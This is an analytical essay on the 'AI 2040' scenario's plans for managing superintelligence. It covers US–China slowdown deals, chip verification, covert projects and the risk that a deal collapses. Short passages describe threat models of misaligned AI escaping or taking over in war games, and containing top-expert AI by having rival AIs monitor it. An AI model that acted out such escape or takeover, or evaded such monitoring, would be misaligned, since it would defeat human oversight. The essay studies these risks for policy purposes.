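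This imbalance can mislead readers in both directions. Vivid detail makes the plan with the full story seem more convincing, but it also gives critics hundreds of points to attack. The problems with a two-page alternative stay hidden until someone writes it out in the same detail.

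## Comparing the main plans for superintelligence

In *AI 2040*, AI is the main issue of the 2028 US election, and the new president has to decide what to do about it. The scenario offers five plans, labelled A, B, C, D and S. Earlier posts on AI safety used some of these letters differently.

### Five choices for a president

The D in Plan D stands for "default" or "do nothing". AI companies race one another and hand more and more of their research to AI. The government helps them, and puts AI systems in charge of designing weapons and running factories because it fears that China will do the same. The plan ends in superintelligence within a few years, with little time to check that it is safe. Kokotajlo objected to the plan in July, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks that AI systems built in a race would more likely than not turn on people,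 and that if they stayed obedient, one to three companies would command them.

Plan C, or "burn the lead", continues the race but has America use its lead over China to work on safety. The government regulates the leading companies, which then try to finish an aligned superintelligence before China builds its own. The rules can't delay the companies by more than a few months, or China would win. Even if that were enough time to solve alignment, which Kokotajlo doubts, a handful of American executives or officials would still control the only superintelligence.

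Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects to lengthen the lead. If this works, American researchers have more time, so the risk of losing control should fall. But China might retaliate, and more effective sabotage would leave one country more dominant.

A president could also end up with one of these plans after trying for a deal. In the short scenarios for B, C and D, the United States negotiates with China, but the talks fail because Washington won't let China verify American compliance.

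Under Plan S (short for "shut it all down"), governments agree to stop making AI more capable. People keep using existing systems, and in the version compared here, companies can build more data centres to run them. Kokotajlo guesses that these systems alone would change the next twenty years about as much as the internet did. The plan ends when governments agree on a safe way to resume, or when the agreement breaks down. While the agreement holds, nobody builds the most dangerous systems, and Kokotajlo grants that Plan S might prevent concentration of power even better than Plan A.

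Plan A, the slowdown agreed with China, bans intelligence explosions and pauses at top-expert-level AI until researchers solve alignment. Its slower pace and published research are meant to reduce both dangers. But regulators might wrongly approve a dangerous system, which is the failure the plan's authors fear most. Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo intends the plan as a minimum standard, so that a politician who proposes something else should be able to say where it leads and whether that outcome is at least as good.

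### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compared a similar set of options more than a year before *AI 2040* appeared. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that began with AI safety research and now focuses more on policy. They rated four scenarios by their risk of loss of control, misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and bad lock-in, meaning harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

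| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch development | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would have to find the relevant chips, monitor how they are used and agree on how to respond to an emergency. Having the switch wouldn't commit anyone to using it, as Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee (proceedings on openparliament.ca). He wants governments to be able to strictly limit the most powerful general systems, and says this doesn't mean shutting down all AI development.

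Barnett and Scher do want governments to use the switch eventually. The halt would last until researchers could justify confidence that resuming was safe, which might take decades. They concede that a halt would be hard to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI, and isn't a complete strategy.

In the US national project scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development around the world. Barnett and Scher list seven things the project must do: stay ahead of other countries, keep its AI away from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome any limits in hardware or software, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage, and avoid an authoritarian power grab. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be about 48 per cent. The scenario's main attraction is that a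 single project can impose safeguards centrally and stop dangerous AI from spreading.

Light-touch development resembles the present. It brings economic benefits quickly, and governments don't have to do anything new. But Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of it lasting, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes important to armies and economies. There is already some evidence for this. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the Trump administration went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of an Anthropic model that it feared people could jailbreak. Barnett and Scher also expect companies to release powerful open models, which could help terrorists make biological weapons. They doubt that better defences would offset this risk, since such weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

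Under the threat of sabotage, countries develop AI slowly because their rivals can wreck any project that alarms them. Security is hard to get right because it must be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for foreign governments to monitor projects and interfere with them. Training currently takes many thousands of chips, which makes projects easy to spot, but this could change. Any actual sabotage could also escalate.

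Light-touch development is close to Plan D, and the national project resembles Plan B or C with the government in charge. Plan A has no exact counterpart, though it would need much of the same infrastructure as an off switch. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements and seem to assume that each scenario is already under way. Because a halt protects people only if governments agree to it, a fair comparison also has to include the chance that each plan happens.

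### Slowing down or shutting down

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts that Plan A would work as written. The plan relies on people and AI systems working out alignment together, and he expects them to converge on wrong answers. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Soares says that probably nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to listen. His main hope for Plan A is that it produces evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S.

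Kokotajlo has heard a similar argument from others at MIRI. They think the people in charge would approve AI systems that only seem aligned, so Plan A would never get the trustworthy AI researchers it depends on. He has no decisive answer. He expects a few years of careful work to produce systems that are honest, though not reliably in every situation. But he tells anyone who is really afraid of mistaken approvals to choose Plan S. A shutdown would also spare people much of the upheaval in Plan A, under which only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

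The authors reject a shutdown mainly because it might not last. In passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they point out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after thirty years. They think even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and start another dangerous race. Plan A is supposed to solve alignment before its own deal collapses, so the deal doesn't have to last forever.

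Covert projects are another reason Plan A lets public research continue. If public research stops completely, a secret project with few chips may eventually overtake it. Governments can adjust the speed of public research to keep it ahead, but they can't go too fast, because the secret project would probably copy much of the published research.

Supporters of Plan S have a good reply to the argument about treaties. Plan A also needs a treaty, which lasts about eleven years in the story, and a shutdown that lasted as long as START would last nearly two decades longer than that. Supporters of Plan A therefore need to show that a shutdown is less stable than a slowdown. They can argue that Plan A gives people growing wealth to lose if the deal fails, whereas under a shutdown a new president could win votes by promising the missing growth. But that growth would also leave more chips and more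 capable AI in the world if the deal failed.

The two sides are closer than the names of their plans suggest. The authors think the best versions of Plan S would stop AI progress for several years, use the time to agree on a safe path, and then resume. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how stable the deal would be and whether more capable AI early in the deal would help safety research more than it endangered people. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that deals could hold for decades. If a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese government not to take over the world, he would want a faster plan.

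### The case for keeping a lead

The American government's published strategy is to win the AI race. It is titled *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (listed in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *2025 AI Action Plan*). The plan also supports safety evaluations, biosecurity, and research on how models work inside, so trying to win doesn't have to mean ignoring the dangers.

The best argument for a lead starts from a premise also found in *AI 2040*, that superintelligence could give whoever builds it an advantage nobody else can match. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes this case and describes China as an aggressive adversary with the talent, energy and, for now, chips to compete. If that is right, coming second could mean permanent defeat. If China secretly ignored a slowdown, the United States might lose in this way, and an authoritarian government would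 then control the most powerful technology in the world.

Technology executives have pressed this argument on politicians. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, attended President Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". An opinion article on Fox News argues for winning the race but also calls for emergency plans, including one in case China builds AGI first.

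A lead also helps in negotiations. China accepts the deal in *AI 2040* partly because it is behind, so even someone who favours Plan A might want America to stay ahead until both sides sign. Friedman objects that a shared fear of AI doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead or who gets access to frontier research, and that Plan A gives China much of what it would want. Kokotajlo agrees that publishing the research is a serious concession, because America gives up its lead in algorithms. America would keep its lead in compute. He is open to asking China for more in return.

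Transformer argues that the story of an AI race with China benefits AI companies. That is a good reason to check the companies' claims, but they could still be right about China.

A bigger problem with racing is that China may steal the technology that gives America its lead. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, China has probably penetrated the American AI laboratories, and could use components from its supply chain to spy on or sabotage American data centres. Replacing the suppliers would take years. Those who want to race can answer that America should fix its security first, but then they are also asking for more time.

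A lead over China also does not protect Americans from whoever controls the winning AI. Kokotajlo argues to national security officials that if they want America to win because it is a democracy, they should also want it to remain one. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand the dangers and carry on anyway, perhaps because each considers himself a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or a rival executive. The group accepts that choosing the lesser evil is usually right, but it refuses to campaign for a plan that could so easily end in extinction or dictatorship.

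That refusal makes sense if campaigning can make a better plan possible. A president who tried and failed to get a deal would still have to choose among the remaining plans. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy and that China would cheat could reasonably choose Plan C from the start.

### What the authors' numbers imply

The authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. These numbers are guesses, and some readers are more hopeful. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the plan's advice, predicts that fairly competent governments would roughly follow its broad outlines.

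As an illustration, suppose an attempt at Plan A has a 10 per cent chance of success. The risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if it succeeds, and 60 per cent if it fails or nobody tries. The 60 per cent is an assumption, though it fits Kokotajlo's view that losing control is more likely than not in a race. The total risk with an attempt is

0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 60% = 55.5%

compared with 60 per cent without one. The benefit is small because nine attempts in ten fail.

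A failed attempt might also make things worse. If it raised the fallback risk from 60 to 65 per cent, the total risk would be back at 60 per cent and trying would achieve nothing; any larger increase would make trying worse than not trying. This threshold falls to about 62 per cent if the chance of success is 5 per cent, and rises to about 71 per cent if it is 20 per cent. For people who think the race is fairly safe, an even smaller increase is enough to make trying worse. If the risk without an attempt is 30 per cent and the chance of success is 10 per cent, trying does more harm than good if failure adds two percentage points to the risk.

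Nobody has attempted such a deal, so there is little direct evidence about the fallback risk. The risk depends largely on when the attempt fails. If talks break down before anyone signs, the race probably continues much as before. America might have lost a little of its lead by regulating its own companies first, as Kokotajlo now recommends, but those rules would also have made its AI somewhat safer.

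A deal that collapses after several years is more worrying. Kokotajlo says the world might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much compute, so the new race would be much faster. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model Sarma and colleagues describe, compares this build-up to dry tinder and would rather restrict new compute and let algorithms improve. The AI Futures Project proposes destroying the new compute if the deal ends. Kokotajlo adds that by then researchers would understand AI better and more people would be alert to the danger. He therefore expects the new race to be no worse than if there had never been a deal, and perhaps somewhat better.

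But if governments carry out a deal for years before it collapses, the collapse arguably counts towards Kokotajlo's 15 per cent risk, since that estimate assumes they do Plan A. In that case 15 per cent looks low. The scenario gives a chance of about 48 per cent that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. If 60 per cent of those failures led to catastrophe, they alone would produce a 29 per cent risk. Kokotajlo's lower figure could still be right if many of the failures are partial, or come after researchers have solved most of the problem. In the example, replacing 15 with 29 per cent raises the total risk to about 57 per cent, so the attempt would still be worth making, but by a smaller margin.

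The project has also run about 100 war games, which provide a little more evidence. Most start a few months before AI automates its own research, and they usually end with AI systems that could easily take over if they wanted to. In one game, the AI systems at several companies warned that they might not be able to align their successors and recommended a pause, but the chief executives ordered them to go faster.

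About ten games started instead with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. Because the games assumed that interest, they provide no evidence about whether the two governments would develop it. They also can't be used to estimate how likely the AI is to be aligned, because the person playing the AI decides that.

In about two of those ten games, the governments limited compute without making AI research transparent. Researchers made little progress on alignment over several years, then a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. These games are a fair argument for research transparency, which the players had left out, but real negotiators would probably leave something out too.

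## Ending the race: the US–China deal in AI 2040

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach a deal that the AI Futures Project describes as imperfect and only just in time. After an election in which the candidates compete with bold plans for AI, the new president chooses Plan A in 2029 and proposes joint rules to China, which accepts.

### From the deal to superintelligence

For about six months after the deal, nobody trains new models. Engineers use the time to convert existing data centres to run AI but not train it, and to start building new ones where training can be observed. Customers keep using the AI they already have.

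Without the deal, AI would have reached top-expert level in 2030, and superintelligence about two months later. Instead, companies resume training in the early 2030s under a limit on how capable their models may be. The American and Chinese governments raise this limit together and at the same rate. Around 2035 the best models match top human experts, and the governments stop raising the limit.

They stop there because people can probably still contain an AI system at this level, even if it has the wrong goals, by confining it to a secure data centre and having AI systems from other companies watch it. Human experts can also still judge its work. People probably couldn't do either with superintelligence. Until the pause, scaling continues as long as governments believe they can control the next model. It resumes only when researchers have solved alignment, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours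 that the pause can go on indefinitely if they haven't.

During the pause, a vast number of closely monitored AIs work on alignment research alongside people. They first try to make AI honest enough to trust with the research, then look for designs that people can understand thoroughly or even prove safe.

By 2040 the governments trust the results enough to give AI systems the final say over a few matters, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while people still make ordinary political decisions. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

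The governments could take longer, but not indefinitely, because the deal might collapse and because, as Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten, chips and algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given model halves every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 100 in ten years, and inspectors can't watch every building that could hold 100 chips. Governments could easily slow this progress, but Alexander thinks stopping it might take authoritarian measures or slowing the whole economy.

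### What the deal bans and allows

The main ban is on intelligence explosions. Nor may a company train frontier models outside the monitored sites, or above the current limit.

Most of the industry's ordinary business remains legal. Companies sell AI, compete for customers and build more data centres, and customers' conversations stay private. Developers have to publish how they train their models, but they keep the weights to themselves. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's explanation that anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards, or use the model to start an intelligence explosion in secret.

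*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a rival agreement, also led by the United States and China. It would cap the number of calculations used in training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while leaving today's applications alone. A numerical cap is much easier to check than a rule against going too fast, but it gets weaker as algorithms improve. The agreement therefore has to stop research too, and some research needs little more than a whiteboard and a few chips. Plan A keeps research legal and relies on governments being able to see it.

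Under Plan A, each government regulates its own companies. There is no global regulator, but the countries agree to let one another see the research. If Chinese officials dislike an experiment at an American company, they can complain, bargain or threaten, and the Americans can do the same. Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials were in constant contact about strategy and supplies while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. Within a year or two, most major countries have joined what the scenario calls the Consortium.

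This arrangement suits two governments that don't trust each other, since neither has to obey an outsider. It also avoids creating an office that could order every AI developer in the world to stop. Ambitious people would want to control such an office. The drawback is that nobody can settle a dispute.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's openness, but its first objection is that the plan is only half a deal, because it describes in detail how to make the use of compute visible but gives no procedure for deciding which uses to permit. For example, the American company might say its experiment is alignment research, while Chinese experts think it is self-improvement in disguise. Both sides could read the same logs and still disagree, and the only remaining threat would be to leave the deal.

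Kokotajlo accepts that the early years would be messy and hopes that a more formal process, with technical experts making the judgements, would develop later. Negotiators could help that process develop by setting up a standing commission from the outset, as the START treaties did. Those commissions couldn't overrule either side, but they gave officials a place to argue over complaints before they escalated into crises.

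### How each side checks on the other

The deal has to work even if each government assumes that the other will cheat whenever it can. Inspectors therefore start with the chips, because frontier training needs large data centres, while an algorithm fits on a memory stick. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the compute used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Inspectors may not have to cover everything else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that strict control of even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful.

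Each government gives the other a list of its large AI data centres, which Kokotajlo says contain about 99 per cent of the compute that matters. The other government can check the list against satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* made a similar check of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. The images didn't always match what the companies had announced, which is a good reason not to rely on declarations alone.

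**Registering chips.** Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to the other's factories. Investigators use sales records to trace chips already sold. Alexander reports the team's estimate that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. (This is separate from the 99 per cent figure, which is about where useful compute is located.) The chips they miss could supply a covert project, which the scenario discusses at length.

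Inspectors then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments could begin such visits immediately. It also considers chips that report their own location, which would let inspectors make fewer trips.

Smuggling could ruin this step even if both sides are honest. The United States restricts exports of its best chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions. If the Chinese government doesn't know where the smuggled chips are, it can't show them to anyone, and Washington will suspect a secret project. Kokotajlo would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them. He says that China knowing where its chips are matters more for a deal than America knowing.

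**Separating training from serving customers.** Governments divide the data centres into training sites and customer sites. Only the training sites publish logs of their activity, so engineers have to make sure that nobody secretly trains a model at a customer site. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while a chatbot's answers take up very little data. Engineers can therefore restrict the connections between groups of chips, which makes a large training run impractical but still lets the site serve its customers. They can also make the cable out of the building so slow that stealing a model's weights through it would take decades.

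To limit a site to approved models, the two sides agree on a fixed copy of each model and the code that runs it. Network taps record the data passing between the chips, and the site's operator immediately hands over a digital fingerprint of the record so that any later change can be detected. Inspectors pick random samples, and a separate computer with no outside connection runs the approved model on the same inputs and compares the results. If the chips were training something else, the results won't match.

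A small number of samples can be enough. If 1 per cent of a site's recorded work is illicit, 300 random samples have about a 95 per cent chance of including some of it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a design, which doesn't require a chip that both governments trust. Such a chip would be very hard to produce. But the calculation assumes that the taps capture all the traffic. Traffic on an unnoticed extra cable would escape the check, so inspectors still have to search the building.

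| Method | What it shows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site has, and whether they are switched on | Available now |
| Satellite images | Whether large sites match the declared list | Available now |
| Network taps | What the chips send one another | Ordinary hardware exists, but security and integration need work |
| Kits that limit a site to running models | That nobody is using it for a big training run | One to two years away |
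| Audits that protect secrets | Whether a company broke a rule, and nothing else | Doesn't exist yet |

The audits in the last row would be useful if companies refused to publish their research. Chinese inspectors would bring a device running their own AI systems and connect it to an American company's records. The AI systems would read everything, report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and then be destroyed along with the device. American inspectors would do the same in China.

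Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that the equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, or $50 million to $500 million for a $50 billion one. This may be a little low. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the cost of just the taps inside a data centre at 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the centre's total, and even then the taps could at first only sample the traffic. But even a 3 per cent increase would hardly matter to a company in a hurry to build.

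Time is a bigger problem than money. Alexander thinks the devices would take one to two years to prepare, and Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme could get the whole new system working in 6 to 18 months. On Kokotajlo's estimate, a programme that began in January 2027 would finish between July 2027 and July 2028. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as some forecasters expect, the equipment could easily arrive too late.

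Kokotajlo denies that a deal has to wait for verification devices. Inspectors could go to every data centre tomorrow and touch the chips to confirm that they are cold, and so not running. A full shutdown would be easy to verify, but it would be extremely expensive because the chips would earn nothing, and it would leave their customers without AI. A government might accept that for a few weeks in an emergency, but accepting it for a year would be a much harder decision, so work on the devices now makes a later deal far more likely. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and, in the same set of proposals, urges America to extend its lead.

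### An economy that doubles every year

"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The scenario forecasts that the American economy will be growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, even though nobody is allowed to build AI smarter than the best human experts.

The forecast depends on the number of workers. The human workforce grows slowly, but the AI workforce grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, and the team expects it to double once or twice a year. Suppose AI does 1 per cent as much work as people do, doubles every year, and output rises in line with the total amount of work. The economy grows by 1 per cent in the first year. After five doublings it grows by 24 per cent a year, and after nine by 84 per cent.

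The countries in the scenario decide that unlimited growth would be dangerous. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America's would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, enough to restart an arms race. They therefore limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping the production of compute and robots. Companies trade permits under the cap, and in 2032 a permit for one more robot costs about $200,000. The money helps fund a dividend for citizens, most of whom no longer have jobs.

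There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. Output rises in line with the number of workers only if nothing else is scarce, and a billion extra engineers would still have to wait for electricity, land, planning permission and the results of slow experiments. The numbers also depend heavily on robots, because AI without them can only do desk work, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the scenario doesn't explain its robot forecasts in enough detail. Some people will also prefer a human teacher or a handmade table, as Kokotajlo accepts.

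Differences in the growth rate compound over time. An economy growing at 85 per cent a year is 74 times as large after seven years, compared with about six times as large at 30 per cent, a rate still far beyond anything in American history. Zvi Mowshowitz calls the projections overly optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan would survive much slower growth.

He is probably right about the safety measures, which don't depend on growth. The politics are less certain. Slower growth would leave less money for people who lose their jobs, and a country would give up less by leaving the deal. On the other hand, the world would accumulate fewer chips for a new race, and the two governments might not need the cap. That would make negotiations easier, because there is no obvious formula for dividing the cap between them. Dividing it by population would strongly favor China, and dividing it by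 the number of robots each country already had would preserve China's lead in robots.

### Would either government sign?

Some critics of the plan say America would never agree to it, and others say China wouldn't. Mowshowitz tells both groups that if they are right, they should work on an alternative. He takes the symmetry of many complaints as a sign that the scenario gets something right.

Friedman has a more pessimistic explanation for the symmetry. The terms that attract China are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that kept America decisively ahead would look like containment to Beijing. Inspectors can show that both sides are keeping a deal, but they can't bring one about if no terms are acceptable to both.

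Whether such terms exist depends on how likely each side thinks it is to win. Suppose the winner of the race gets all the benefits and the loser gets none. If America thinks it has, say, an 80 per cent chance of winning, it won't accept less than 80 per cent of the benefits. If China is also optimistic and puts its own chance at 40 per cent, it won't accept less than 40 per cent. No deal can satisfy both, because together they want 120 per cent.

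Now suppose both believe that the race has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone. America's expected share from racing falls to 56 per cent and China's to 28, a total of 84 per cent, so a risk-free deal could leave both better off. But if both accept Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15 per cent risk under Plan A, a deal gives them only 85 per cent to divide, which is barely enough for them to agree. With these numbers, a deal is possible only if both put the risk from racing above roughly 29 per cent.

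Real governments don't calculate like this, and a lead in research is hard to divide into percentages. America also can't take back an algorithm once it has been published. But the example does show that a deal requires both governments to fear the race itself, or at least one of them to become less confident of winning.

Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously yet, and that they believe time is on their side. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a US House of Representatives committee in April that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI, and want AI mainly as a general-purpose technology to boost many industries. A government with those aims might readily promise not to build superintelligence, but see no reason to let American inspectors into its data centres.

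The AI Futures Project expects China to change its mind as AI becomes more powerful and the American advantage in compute starts to matter. Friedman objects that this relies on China realizing what is at stake, rather than on an account of what China wants. He has a point, because a Chinese government that realized the importance of superintelligence might decide to race harder. The team's best answer is that China would be racing with far fewer chips.

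If he had to choose, Kokotajlo would guess that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal. American officials may be quicker to worry about loss of control, but a country in the lead can easily persuade itself that everything is fine. The team also expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would have to publish their most valuable secrets. It predicts that the companies will find reasons why a strategy that leaves them in charge is better for humanity.

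Other Americans would lose less from a deal. Kokotajlo argues that even those who don't fear loss of control should fear a power struggle at home, or an attack by a frightened nuclear power before America's lead becomes permanent. Even a would-be dictator can't be sure of winning. But the people most likely to win such a struggle are also the ones who would have to sign the deal.

Kokotajlo hopes that politics can change very quickly in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies within months of Hitler's invasion in 1941, which hardly anyone would have proposed a year earlier. In several of his team's war games, the American and Chinese players suddenly agreed to unplug their data centres, but usually after a superintelligent AI had already escaped, which was too late. A useful shock would have to be frightening enough to change minds while still leaving time to act.

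### Regulating at home first

Richard Ngo thinks the scenario puts too much weight on the race with China, and he expects domestic disputes about AI to matter more. Larsen replied that people in Washington do think in terms of a race. Mowshowitz quotes one reader with the opposite criticism, who thinks the story fails because it underestimates American hostility to China.

Kokotajlo has moved towards Ngo's view. He now thinks the story conceded too much by assuming that the United States can't regulate its companies until China does the same, because much of the American public already wants heavy regulation regardless of what other countries do. He thinks the United States should regulate first and then ask China to match it.

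He has three reasons. A government that has already accepted sacrifices at home is more believable when it calls for restraint than one that is still racing as fast as it can. The rules would also help immediately, which matters if a breakthrough comes during negotiations. And because much Chinese progress depends on copying American ideas, slower American progress would slow China down too.

China would still catch up a little, as he admits, and this weakens one of America's best arguments, that China is losing. Each month that America slows down alone makes China's position slightly better and a deal slightly less attractive to it. The effect is small and the approach makes sense if China mostly follows American research, but if Chinese companies can make major advances on their own, America would lose some of its bargaining power before the talks begin.

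### The talks in late 2026

President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington on 25 September 2026, and both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to a nuclear hotline and quotes both official statements. The statements are almost identical, except that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue".

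The American name for the dialogue is misleading. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants to replace it. The White House said Xi had agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The dialogue is about AI in general, and neither leader promised to do anything about superintelligence in the sense of AI far beyond human ability.

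The summit produced no binding agreement on AI. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke of "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main safeguard. Xi, by contrast, called for AI to remain "under human control". This makes Kokotajlo's guess about which side would be harder to persuade look reasonable, although Xi gave up nothing by publicly calling for human control.

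Both statements scheduled the next exchange for November at the latest. A channel for incidents gives officials on both sides a reason to know one another before an emergency, though it doesn't oblige either country to declare a data centre or admit an inspector. Plan A would need hundreds of such officials. In the scenario they have until 2029, which now looks like a generous deadline.

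## What happens if a party cheats or the deal collapses

If the United States and China sign the deal in *AI 2040* and start counting each other's chips, one government might still cheat by building superintelligence in secret. The agreement might also collapse openly, after both countries have spent years building data centres. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the scenario's writers considers collapse the bigger danger and argues that people underrate it.

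### Why a covert project would be slow

A covert project is a secret AI programme that runs on undeclared chips in breach of the deal. The writers expect it to fall behind the open projects because it would have so few chips. In a comment under the AI Futures Project's launch post, one of them compares about 500,000 hidden chips with about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, measured in units of the Nvidia H100 chip. Half of the world's chips would be used for AI research, giving the open projects about 200 times as much compute for research as the covert one.

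Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so a covert project with 200 times fewer chips than the open projects would be less than 200 times slower. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the team estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By this rule, 200 times the compute makes it about 40 times faster, so the covert project would need about 40 years to do what the open projects could do in one year of unrestricted racing.

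How long a cheater would need depends heavily on how many chips the inspectors miss. The team's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, or a million chips in this example. The project would then need about 25 years to match the same year of racing. If China hid all of the 1.5 per cent that investigators might fail to trace, it would need about 12 years. This is close to the team's own calculation, which Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten as more than a decade.

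These times are too long in one respect, because a covert project could also copy published research. A reader of the scenario's branch about Chinese cheating understood the covert project to reach superintelligence around 2044, and asked why the last year of work should take more than ten years when nearly every new algorithm is public. The writer answered that chips matter more, and that Plan A gets most of its progress from adding chips because nobody can copy them. Copying would still help a lot. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that a covert project could use 38 per cent of the open projects' progress, compared with 7 per cent if researchers worked in isolation and published almost nothing. Stealing model weights would help it even more, so *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* proposes keeping the weights secret.

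The same writer puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the open ones, or comes close enough to force the governments to act, at about 20 per cent. That is high for a plan that assumes both sides will cheat if they can. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it is still very uncertain.

The inspectors' job might also get easier over time. In the story, reliable lie detectors exist by the late 2030s, and an official who refuses to take the test needs a good excuse. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that enforcement is therefore weakest when the deal begins. One of the scenario's writers gives such detectors about a two in three chance of arriving while AI is paused at top-expert level, so the governments can't count on having them.

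### A method that needs far fewer chips

The comparison of chip numbers would mean much less if someone discovered a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One reader of the launch post thinks researchers will probably find such a way and publish it. He wants governments to punish people for spreading such ideas, as they do for nuclear weapons secrets.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the same discovery would also help the open projects. Anyone who thinks a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect a company with a giant data centre to get there in a few months, and should therefore fear the present race even more. If progress instead depends heavily on compute, takeoff will be slower and easier for governments to control.

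I think this is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that the deal is safe. A covert project would ignore the limit that the open projects obey under the deal. If it had a much better method, the governments would have to raise their own limit to stay ahead, perhaps before researchers had solved alignment, and they might not know that the covert project existed.

A better reason for calm is that large jumps in design that work with far less than frontier compute are rare. A commenter on Zvi's post about the plan makes this point and adds that nobody has explained why Plan A would put much more effort into finding them. An obvious possible explanation is the enormous number of AI researchers at work in the scenario by the late 2030s. They are supposed to study alignment, but the team concedes that solving alignment will probably also produce better algorithms.

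If American and Chinese officials watched each other's research but kept it secret from everyone else, both governments would learn of an efficient method, and each could use it without the other knowing. The team also worries that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. It is open to stricter rules if there is political will for them.

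### How the deal might decay

The AI Futures Project estimates that the deal has a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years, which is equivalent to a steady risk of about 6 per cent a year. At that rate the chance is 28 per cent after five years and 73 per cent after twenty. The real risk would probably rise and fall with elections and crises, but the calculation explains why the team wants to finish the difficult research in about a decade. Among past arms agreements, the START treaties lasted about thirty years before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two.

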